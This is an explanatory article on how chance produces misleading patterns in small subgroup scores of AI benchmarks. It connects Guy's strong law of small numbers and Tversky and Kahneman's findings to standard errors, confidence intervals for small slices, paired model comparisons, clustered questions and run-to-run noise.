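# Chance patterns in the subgroup scores of AI benchmarks

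## Benchmark slices and Guy's law of small numbers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Each question or task is called an item. In the simplest case, a program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and the model's score is the share of items it got right. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly scores 80%.

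Benchmark scores appear in the system cards that developers release with new models, in the papers that introduce benchmarks, and in accounts by outside evaluators. The term "evaluation report" covers all of these. Besides a total, an evaluation report usually gives scores for subgroups of the benchmark, or slices, such as chemistry and law, or Polish and Swahili. An evaluator can often slice the same 1,000 items in several ways, since a hard chemistry question in Polish belongs to a subject, a language and a level of difficulty.

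Subgroup scores can help a developer decide what to fix, since a low score in organic chemistry points to a place to look and a total of 80% does not. Totals can also hide unequal treatment. If nine tenths of a benchmark's items are in English and the rest are in Swahili, a model that gets 90% of the English items and 50% of the Swahili items right still scores 86% overall. In safety testing, a single slice can outweigh the others. If a model refuses dangerous requests in 49 categories but complies in the fiftieth, people will find that category.

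A score describes one run on one set of items, but readers of an evaluation report mostly want to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Twenty items on contract law represent all the contract-law questions that the benchmark could have included. The model's true accuracy on that slice is the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of such questions. Nobody can observe true accuracy, so the score is only an estimate of it, and 20 items give a much rougher estimate than 1,000.

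A model's score on a small slice can be far from its true accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items in 50 slices of 20, one for each subject, and a model has a true accuracy of 80% on every slice, so it has no strong or weak subjects. On average it gets 16 of the 20 items in a slice right, but the number varies by chance, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin do not always give 10 heads. Among the 50 scores, the evaluators notice a 100% in astronomy, where the model got all 20 items right, and a 60% in contract law, where it got 12. They report astronomy as a particular strength and contract law as a weakness that users should bear in mind.

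They have copied the scores correctly, but both of their conclusions about the model are wrong. Readers will probably not notice, because both conclusions are easy to explain. The web has plenty of good writing about astronomy, and contracts depend on fine points of wording. Either explanation might be true of some model, but these scores differ only by chance. Someone who saw only the report could not find this out, since a model with a real weakness in contract law could also score 12 out of 20. We can calculate how often chance alone produces such scores. Mistaking them for discoveries is an older problem, and mathematicians have met a version of it in a field that involves no randomness.

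### Too few small numbers

Richard Guy (1916–2020), a mathematician at the University of Calgary, collected patterns in the whole numbers, especially ones that look convincing and then stop. He summed up the collection in a half-joking principle: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." He called it the strong law of small numbers, a play on the strong law of large numbers, which is a probability theorem about averages over long runs. Martin Gardner brought Guy's law to the public in December 1980, quoting it from an unpublished paper of Guy's in a *Scientific American* column on patterns among the primes. The published version, Guy (1988), gave 35 examples in *The American Mathematical Monthly* and won the Lester R. Ford Award the next year.

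Guy's law is that there are too few small numbers for all the places they are needed in mathematics. There are only nine positive whole numbers below 10 and 99 below 100, but every sequence, count and property whose first values have to be whole numbers draws on the same supply, and most of these start low. *Sloane's Gap* (2011) studies how often each number occurs in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of sequences that mathematicians have thought worth recording. The number 15 occurs 34,183 times and the number 1729 only 380 times. The general decline is steep but uneven (1728, which is 12 × 12 × 12, occurs 622 times and 1730 only 106), and the counts partly reflect the tastes of the people who fill the database.

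When enough sequences draw on the same few small numbers, some must coincide. Suppose the first five terms of a sequence are whole numbers that start at 1, keep rising and go no higher than 16. There are exactly 1,365 such openings, because the other four terms must come from the fifteen numbers from 2 to 16. Any list of 1,366 different sequences of this sort therefore includes at least two that agree on all five terms, even if they are unrelated.

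The opening shared by the most sequences is probably 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In seminar slides based on Guy's papers, Mahoney lists four sequences that begin this way. The whole numbers continue with 6. The powers of primes (with 1 included) skip 6 and continue 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The deficient numbers, which are greater than the sum of their smaller divisors, also skip 6 but continue 7, 8, 9, 10, 11. The fourth sequence is the narcissistic numbers, each of which equals the sum of its digits raised to the power of the number of digits. All the numbers from 1 to 9 qualify trivially, and the next is 153, which equals 1³ + 5³ + 3³.

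Apart from crowding, small numbers are also a poor sample of numbers in general. MathWorld's *Small Number* repeats some of Guy's facts: a tenth of the first 100 numbers are squares, a quarter of the numbers below 100 are primes, and every number below 10 except 6 is a power of a prime. These proportions fall as the range grows. Only 31 of the first 1,000 numbers are squares, about 3%. So a person who works through the first few cases of a problem by hand is working where special properties are most common.

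### Patterns that stop and a pattern that goes on

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle cut the disc into pieces. One point gives 1 piece, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The doubling stops there, because six points give at most 31 pieces and seven give at most 57.

The true count follows from watching what each new line does. It adds one piece, plus one more for every line that it crosses inside the circle. (The points have to lie so that no three lines cross at the same spot.) The total is therefore one, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Five points have 10 lines and 5 crossings, which makes 16. Six points have 15 lines and 15 crossings, which makes 31. In general there is a line for each pair of points and a crossing for each set of four, so that *n* points give

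1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4) = (*n*⁴ − 6*n*³ + 23*n*² − 18*n* + 24) / 24

pieces, where C(*n*, *k*) stands for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

Nothing in this formula doubles, but the answers double four times in a row. The reason becomes clear after a little algebra, which shows that the formula equals the number of ways to choose at most four things from *n* − 1. With five points or fewer, there are at most four things to choose from, so every selection is allowed and the number of selections is a power of two. With six points there are five things, and the selection containing all five is too big, so the count is 31 instead of 32. The sequence reaches a power of two again at ten points, where the answer is 256, because exactly half of the 512 possible selections from nine things contain four or fewer.

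A more famous case comes from Pierre de Fermat, who studied numbers of the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1 in the seventeenth century. For *n* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 they are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime, and Fermat proposed that every number of this form is prime. In the following century, Leonhard Euler showed that the next one, 4,294,967,297, is not prime, because it equals 641 × 6,700,417.

Long division isn't needed to show that 641 is a factor of 2³² + 1. Since 641 = 5 × 2⁷ + 1, the number 5 × 2⁷ leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by 641. Raising both to the fourth power shows that 5⁴ × 2²⁸ leaves remainder 1. Since 641 also equals 5⁴ + 2⁴, 5⁴ can be replaced with −2⁴. So −2³² leaves remainder 1, which means 641 divides 2³² + 1.

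Fermat's five confirmations were weaker evidence than they looked. Primes are common among small numbers and gradually become rarer. Roughly one odd number in three is prime near 257, one in five or six near 65,537, and one in eleven near four billion. His numbers grow so fast that the first few fall where primes are common, and the next is too large to check comfortably by hand.

The sequence 31, 331, 3331, 33331 and so on stays prime for longer. Its first seven members, up to 33,333,331, are prime, but the eighth, 333,333,331, is 17 × 19,607,843. Here the run is long partly because none of the six smallest primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) can divide any member, whereas most composite numbers are divisible by at least one of them. Multiplying any member by 3 and adding 7 gives a power of ten, as in 3 × 31 + 7 = 100. A prime other than 3 can therefore divide a member only if some power of ten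 leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by that prime. This never happens for 2, 5, 7, 11 or 13. For example, powers of ten leave only the remainders 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 12 when divided by 13. The prime 3 is ruled out because the digits of each member add up to one more than a multiple of 3. The smallest prime that can divide a member is 17, which divides the eighth member and every sixteenth member after that.

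Unlike the previous three patterns, the next one continues. If pennies are laid out in a hexagon, with one in the middle and rings of 6, 12, 18 and 24 around it, the totals after each step are 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61. These are the hexagonal or "hex" numbers. Their running sums are 1, 1 + 7 = 8, 8 + 19 = 27, 64 and 125, which are the cubes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These five terms are no stronger evidence for a pattern than 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 were, and a reader who has just seen three patterns fail will expect this one to fail too.

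The pattern continues forever. A cube built from small blocks, with *n* blocks along each edge, can be enlarged by adding one layer over three faces that meet at a corner. The new layer needs three squares of *n*² blocks, three rods of *n* blocks to fill the edges between them, and one block for the corner. The total is 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 blocks, which is the formula for the next hex number. The layer even looks like a hexagon when viewed straight from the corner. Each hex number is therefore the difference between two consecutive cubes, so the sum of the first *n* hex numbers is always *n*³.

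The hex numbers also appear in another of the genuine patterns. Crossing out every third whole number and taking running totals of the rest gives 1, 3, 7, 12, 19, 27, 37 and so on. Crossing out every second one of these leaves the hex numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, whose running totals are the cubes. Alfred Moessner noticed that such crossing-out schemes yield squares, cubes and higher powers, and Oskar Perron proved it. The two odd-looking coincidences here have a common source, which no one could have learned from the first few terms alone.

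Guy deliberately mixed true patterns with false ones. The Mathematical Association of America's short summary of the paper wrongly describes all 35 patterns as failing on closer inspection. That would spoil the exercise, because a reader could get every answer right by distrusting every pattern. Mahoney's slides include 18 of the patterns, six of them genuine, and each is put to a vote before the answer appears.

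### You can't tell by looking

Guy also stated his law as a theorem, "You can't tell by looking." *Richard K. Guy (1916-2020)* (2020), an obituary essay, records his view that the theorem also applies outside mathematics and his joke that it can be proved by intimidation. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018), a long survey, gives the theorem its own entry on the ground that some principles, such as the pigeonhole principle, are indispensable even though they are too simple to count as theorems.

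Checking more cases may not expose a coincidence. In 1990 Guy published a sequel, "The Second Strong Law of Small Numbers", in *Mathematics Magazine*, with dozens of further examples and a new motto, "When two numbers look equal, it ain't necessarily so." One example, as described by Weisstein in *Strong Law of Small Numbers*, concerns the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. Rounding up the powers of *e* (about 2.718) with exponents −½, 0, ½, 1, 1½ and so on to whole numbers gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, which are the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The next Fibonacci number is 89, but the next rounded power is 91. The Fibonacci numbers grow by a factor that settles near 1.618 and the powers of *e* by a factor of about 1.649 at each half step, so rounding hides the difference while the numbers are small.

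A false pattern can hold for far more than ten terms. *Fibonacci Forgeries* (1995), a *Scientific American* column on Guy's law, ends with the sequence 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on up to 331 and 337. These are the first 67 odd primes, but the rule behind the sequence picks out the numbers *n* above 1 that divide 2^(*n*−1) − 1 exactly. Every odd prime does so, by Fermat's little theorem, but composite numbers very rarely do. The first that does is 341, or 11 × 31. The Prime Pages, an online reference on prime numbers, give a longer-lasting example in their entry *law of small numbers*. The numbers *n*¹⁷ + 9 and (*n* + 1)¹⁷ + 9 have no common factor from *n* = 1 until *n* reaches a 52-digit value, which is too large for any computer to reach by checking the cases one by one.

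| Pattern | How long it holds | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a circle double with each point | 5 terms | 31, where doubling gives 32 |
| 2^(2^*n*) + 1 is prime | 5 terms | 641 × 6,700,417 |
| 31, 331, 3331, … are prime | 7 terms | 17 × 19,607,843 |
| Half-step powers of *e*, rounded up, are Fibonacci numbers | 10 terms | 91, where Fibonacci gives 89 |
| Numbers *n* that divide 2^(*n*−1) − 1 are the odd primes | 67 terms | 341 = 11 × 31 |
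| *n*¹⁷ + 9 and (*n* + 1)¹⁷ + 9 share no factor | about 8 × 10⁵¹ terms | a common factor |
| Sums of hex numbers are cubes | for ever | the next cube |

The length of the run is a bad guide to whether the pattern is real. *Fibonacci Forgeries* also gives the most general reason for this. For any finite list of numbers and any choice of next number, there is a polynomial (a sum of multiples of powers of *n*) that produces the list followed by that number. One of the guests therefore always answers 19 when asked for the next term, and strictly speaking he is never wrong. The first terms of a sequence do not determine a rule, and only further knowledge about where the numbers come from narrows the choice.

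Two polynomials show how much such knowledge can do. Mahoney gives the formula 9*x*² − 231*x* + 1523, whose value is prime for every whole number *x* from 0 to 39. The pattern does not continue forever, because at *x* = 1523 each of the three terms is a multiple of 1523, so the value is too, and it is not prime. This argument goes back to Christian Goldbach and works, with small changes, against any polynomial that is supposed to give only primes. For the hex numbers, by contrast, four cases are enough to prove the pattern. Their formula has no power higher than *n*², so the formula for their sums has none higher than *n*³, and two such formulas that agree at four values agree everywhere. The first four sums, 1, 8, 27 and 64, therefore prove that the sum of the first *n* hex numbers is always *n*³.

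Doron Zeilberger's position paper *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law* (2016) makes the fair point that those tales should not be overstated. A few cases can be ample evidence when we know what sort of rule is at work, but without that knowledge even forty can be almost worthless. The Prime Pages entry similarly advises looking for a proof, or at least a rough argument for why the pattern should hold, before conjecturing anything.

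Guy restated his law in several alliterative slogans, which describe two opposite errors. "Superficial similarities spawn spurious statements" and "Capricious coincidences cause careless conjectures" are about seeing a pattern that is not there. "Early exceptions eclipse eventual essentials" and "Initial irregularities inhibit incisive intuition" are about missing a real pattern because the first cases break it. *Richard K. Guy (1916-2020)* gives his standard example of the second error, the rule that all primes are odd, which fails only for the first prime, 2. Another example is the rule that every prime is one more or one less than a multiple of 6. Anybody who tested it only on the first two primes, 2 and 3, would see it fail both times and reject it, even though it holds for every later prime.

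Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Someone who demands long runs of agreement before believing a pattern will publish fewer careless conjectures but also overlook more true ones. The same goes for the invented benchmark. The evaluators who reported a strength in astronomy and a weakness in contract law made the error described in the first pair of slogans. If the model really had been weak in contract law, with a true accuracy of 65% there, it might still have got 16 of those 20 items right. The slice would then have looked ordinary, and the evaluators would have missed the weakness. A rule that tells evaluators to ignore odd-looking slices makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

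### The other law of small numbers

Psychologists use "law of small numbers" to mean something different. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term in 1971, also as a joke on the law of large numbers. Under that law, a large random sample will very probably resemble the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman claimed that people, including trained researchers, believe this of small samples too.

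In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, a reprint of the original paper, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) used a questionnaire to ask people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. Respondents then estimated the probability that 10 more subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result on a somewhat more lenient test that counts only effects in the predicted direction. The median estimate was 0.85.

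One can check this with the figures in the question. The first result lay 2.23 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the deviation that chance produces). Suppose the first experiment measured the effect exactly right, which is a generous assumption. With half as many subjects, the second result should be smaller by a factor of √2, or about 1.58 standard errors on average. The lenient test requires 1.645, so the second experiment has about a 0.47 chance of succeeding. The respondents, who run experiments professionally, had put it at 0.85. Both groups of respondents were small, as noted in the paper, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

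Guy's law is about numbers and would hold even if nobody looked at them. A mathematician with flawless judgment would still find that the number of pieces of a circle goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Tversky and Kahneman's law is about how people judge samples, and it doesn't require a large collection of sequences or slices, since a single small sample is enough to mislead someone who expects it to closely resemble the whole. Both laws apply to the invented evaluation report. A reader who takes 12 right answers out of 20 as a close measure of the model's grasp of contract law trusts a small sample just as the psychologists did. The evaluators also had 50 slices from which to pick contract law, which is much closer to the problem Guy described.

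## What chance does to one small slice

The evaluators in the invented report noticed contract law only after seeing 50 scores. Suppose instead that they had chosen it before the test and looked at no other slice. If the model's true accuracy on contract law is still 80%, how far is its score on 20 items likely to be from 80%?

### The standard error of a score

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the true accuracy is *p*, the result on a random item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, and its average is *p*. Its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers among *n* independent items has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The square root of this is the typical deviation in items, and dividing by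 *n* turns it into the standard error of the score:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 20 items and a true accuracy of 80%, the number of correct answers has a variance of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.8 items, or 8.9 percentage points. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. To measure each of the 50 slices as precisely as the total, the benchmark would need 1,000 items per slice, or 50,000 altogether.

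In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to print the standard error under every score, along with the number of questions. He treats the questions as a random sample from the unlimited supply over which true accuracy is defined. Real benchmarks are not random samples, because their makers collect whatever questions they can find or write. The standard error does not account for any bias this introduces.

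For 20 items, the exact probability of *k* right answers is C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20−*k*). The model scores exactly 80% about 22% of the time, and between 70% and 90% about 84% of the time. It gets all 20 items right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and 12 or fewer right with probability 3.2%. Scores of 60% and 100% are equally far from 80%, but a score of 60% or lower is more likely than a perfect score because the distribution has a longer tail on the low side.

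An evaluator who would have reported either a surprisingly low or a surprisingly high score has to add the two probabilities, which gives 4.4%. This is the p-value of a score of 60%, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference, and it is just under the conventional limit of 5%. So for a slice chosen in advance, 12 out of 20 is some evidence of a weakness, and 20 out of 20 is somewhat better evidence of a strength. These calculations don't apply if the evaluator picked the slice from among 50 because of its score.

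Small samples can still reveal large differences. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports results on 59 competition problems, with a margin of about 13 to 16 points either way, and treats them as descriptive only. One model's score fell about 48 points after further training, from 69.9% to 22.0%. That is far more than the margin, which would have covered a drop of 10 points.

### Only 21 possible scores

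A slice of 20 items has only 21 possible scores: 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Any 22 models must therefore include two with the same score on the slice, just as any 1,366 of the short sequences described earlier must include two with the same opening. This is the closest counterpart in benchmarks to the crowding behind Guy's law.

Two models usually tie long before the twenty-second is tested, because scores bunch together. If five models all have a true accuracy of 80% and their results are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least two of them tie. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard items, which makes ties even more likely. A shared score of 85% is therefore poor evidence that two models have the same ability, let alone that they learned from the same data.

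A perfect score also carries less information than it seems to. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time, compared with 36% of the time for a model at 95% and 82% for one at 99%. A score of 20 out of 20 therefore makes a true accuracy of 80% unlikely, but it hardly distinguishes 95% from 99%.

Mathematics contests are a common real example. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two papers of 15 problems a year, so there are only 31 possible scores for a model that takes both once. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and at a true accuracy of 50% the standard error is 9.1 points. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls accuracy comparisons on the 2025 contest questionable because it has only 30 problems and the models' answers vary between runs.

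Strong models also get similar scores near the top of the scale. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists a best score of 98.13%, with two models from different companies tied for second at 96.88%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have become too high to be useful.

When a contest is split into subgroups, each answer changes a subgroup's score by more. Epoch AI, a research organization, sorts competition problems by difficulty, and one of its levels contains only four AIME problems. The best score on those four was GPT-5's 69%, which would match 11 right answers in 16 attempts. Epoch AI warned readers about the small sample and added 15 problems of similar difficulty from another contest. GPT-5 scored 78% on the added problems.

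*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) has even smaller slices. It reports AIME scores by year after removing problems that overlapped with training or validation data. The paper notes that this left only two problems from 2022 and four from 2023. The models answered each problem 16 times, so the 2022 score can take 33 values instead of three and looks more exact, but it still describes only two problems.

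### Better intervals for small slices

Evaluators don't know the true accuracy, so they usually use the score instead to calculate the standard error. They then report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. The 95% means that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such intervals should contain the true accuracy. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve.

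With 20 items, the substitution produces misleading intervals near the ends of the scale. A model that gets all 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that it never makes mistakes. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results. Their cases include a 20-question test in which a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter, and a single AIME exam of 15 problems.

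The usual intervals also miss the true accuracy too often. The invented model's interval excludes its true accuracy of 80% whenever the model gets 19 or 20 items right, or 11 or fewer. By the binomial distribution, the interval contains the true accuracy 92.1% of the time instead of 95%. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, that falls to 64%, mainly because every perfect score produces an interval with no width.

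Bowyer and colleagues tested this more widely by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets in all. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed answers many times, also did poorly. For example, if all 20 answers are right, every resample also has a perfect score, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

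Three older methods avoid intervals of zero width. Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval contains every value of *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. For a perfect score on *n* items, this means 1 − *p* ≤ 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). With 20 items, the lower end is 83.9%.

The "exact" interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and allows up to 2.5% in each tail. For a perfect score on 20 items, its lower end is the value of *p* at which *p*²⁰ is 0.025, or 83.2%. The interval is often wider than necessary because the number of right answers has to be a whole number.

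A Bayesian interval starts from a judgment about which accuracies are plausible before the test and updates it with the answers. If all accuracies are equally plausible at the start, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of this distribution.

| Method | 12 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
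|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (CLT) | 38.5–81.5% | 85.4–104.6% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 38.7–78.1% | 76.4–99.1% | 83.9–100% |
| Exact | 36.1–80.9% | 75.1–99.9% | 83.2–100% |
| Bayesian | 38.4–78.2% | 76.2–98.8% | 83.9–99.9% |

For 12 right answers, the usual and exact intervals narrowly include 80%, and the other two narrowly exclude it. This difference matters less than the width of the intervals. All four are about 40 points wide, so the model could be poor at contract law or close to its average.

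In the simulations, Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, as intended, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The setup favored the Bayesian method because the simulated accuracies followed the same even distribution that it assumes, so they also tried other distributions. The Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the usual one. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracy 95.6% of the time for the invented model, but only 92.5% of the time for a model with a true accuracy of 95% on 20 items.

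Miller relies on the CLT and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary scores, but he has large sets of questions in mind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works for thousands of questions, and they deliberately name no size at which it becomes safe. They also point out that it can fail on small parts of a large benchmark. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems. An evaluator can reasonably use the usual interval for the total score and still need a different kind of interval for every slice.

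### Comparing two models on the same slice

Suppose model A gets 17 of the 20 contract-law items right and model B gets 13, a lead of 20 percentage points. The two scores don't show which items the models differed on. Say both models got the same 12 items right and the same two wrong. Of the other six, A alone got five right and B alone got one.

The 14 items with matching results don't help show which model is better. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced a test that uses only the disagreements. If the models have the same true accuracy, each disagreement is equally likely to favor A or B. Six disagreements therefore have 64 equally likely outcomes, and 14 of them are at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 in either direction. The p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22, so a 20-point lead on this slice is quite ordinary for two equally good models.

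When two models disagree on six items and one model gets all six right, the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five items, it is 2/32, or about 0.06. A lead of fewer than six items therefore can't reach the conventional 5% limit in this test, however many items the models agree on. On a 20-item slice, a six-item lead is 30 percentage points. If each model is right on some of the disagreements, the lead must be larger. A split of 7 to 1 is not enough, with a p-value of 0.07, but 8 to 1 is.

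McNemar's original version approximates the coin tosses with a smooth curve. For a 5 to 1 split, it gives a p-value of 0.10, less than half the exact figure. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) also uses the exact test, but counts only one direction because it tests whether a compressed model has become worse. This one-sided test would give 7/64, or 0.11, for the same split, but it is fair only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the answers.

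On larger sets of questions, pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models that each score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large, because most of the chance variation from the choice of questions affects both models equally. With enough questions, the researchers' test could detect a 0.3-point drop in accuracy.

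In a planning example, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. He mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference. His own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number needed to about 727. The example also assumes that the evaluator can see each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one answer per question, scored right or wrong, the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions. By the same formula, an evaluator with a slice of 20 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more.

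### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations treat the items as independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong.

Suppose the contract-law slice consists of four contracts with five questions on each. If the model always got all five questions on a contract right or all five wrong, the slice would contain only four independent observations. The standard error at a true accuracy of 80% would then be 20 points instead of 8.9.

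The link is usually weaker. Statisticians measure it with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they always match. With *m* questions in each group, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. For groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the standard error is 13.3 points and the 20 questions give about as much information as nine independent ones.

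Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, borrowed from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average score. It then adds these products, divided by *n*², to the ordinary variance. If results within groups tend to match, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. The questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only about 10%. In the simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the size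 of the groups and how similar the results were within each group.

Whether a slice contains groups of related questions depends on how the benchmark is divided. MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and Miller found that the clustered standard error for the whole benchmark was almost twice the ordinary one. A slice for a single language contains each problem only once, so it does not have this kind of grouping. Different language slices still share the same problems, so a comparison between two of them should be paired.

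Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 arithmetic problems from a larger pool. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, about the same as for the invented 20-item slice. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the right value in only 51% of draws, instead of 95%.

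Grouping matters less when the members of a group have less in common. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where ρ was typically about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need a fair number of groups, and a small slice may not have enough. The bootstrap version, which resamples whole templates, gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained it, because resampling a single group returns the same group every time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small simulated benchmarks, though a Bayesian model that included the groups did well.

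Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary intervals to match. This brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on the concentrated sets of problems. A developer with older models' answers to the same benchmark could do this with almost no extra work.

### Running the same items again

A language model's answer to a question can change from one run to the next because the model picks each piece of the answer at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A score therefore depends on luck in the answers as well as luck in which questions were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls luck in the answers prediction noise and luck in the questions data noise.

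A model with 80% accuracy could, at one extreme, have an 80% chance of answering each possible question correctly. Its score on 20 questions would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points from run to run, and averaging many runs would bring it close to 80%. At the other extreme, the model always gets the same four fifths of possible questions right and the rest wrong. Repeated runs on the same 20 questions would give the same score, but another 20 questions could give a very different one. The standard error for a single run is 8.9 points in both cases, because *p*(1 − *p*) already includes variation from both the choice of questions and the model's answers. Adding run-to-run variation to this standard error would count that variation twice.

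Real models fall between the extremes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model either always solved or always failed a problem in about 80% of cases. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model, and by 23% at most. If the same 14% reduction held for a slice of 20, a standard error of 8.9 points would fall to about 7.7. The experiment used a fairly low temperature, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

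Answers vary more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For several agents the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which would correspond to about 7.5 points on a slice of 20 similar tasks.

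Setting the temperature to zero should make the answers repeatable, but the agents' scores still varied. Kübler and colleagues explain that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware or with other requests being handled at the same time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score, because this changes the model's behavior and can turn variation between repeated answers into variation between questions, which repeating the test can't reduce.

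Measurements on other small benchmarks vary widely. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, two of which had only 30 and 40 problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Fifteen points seems too high for a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce one above 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst runs. They advise averaging at least ten runs, which makes sense either way.

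Averages over several runs can also vary. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small model answered every problem in one contest eight times, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. The averages were 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1%. A larger model's averages on the same contest ranged from 44.6% to 45.8%.

Marking can also add random variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95-task test, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task results were independent, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points at the runs' average score. With 23 runs the excess could be chance, but the marking could also plausibly cause it. An AI judge writes new criteria each time it marks the test, so strict or lenient marking in one run could shift many task results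 in the same direction.

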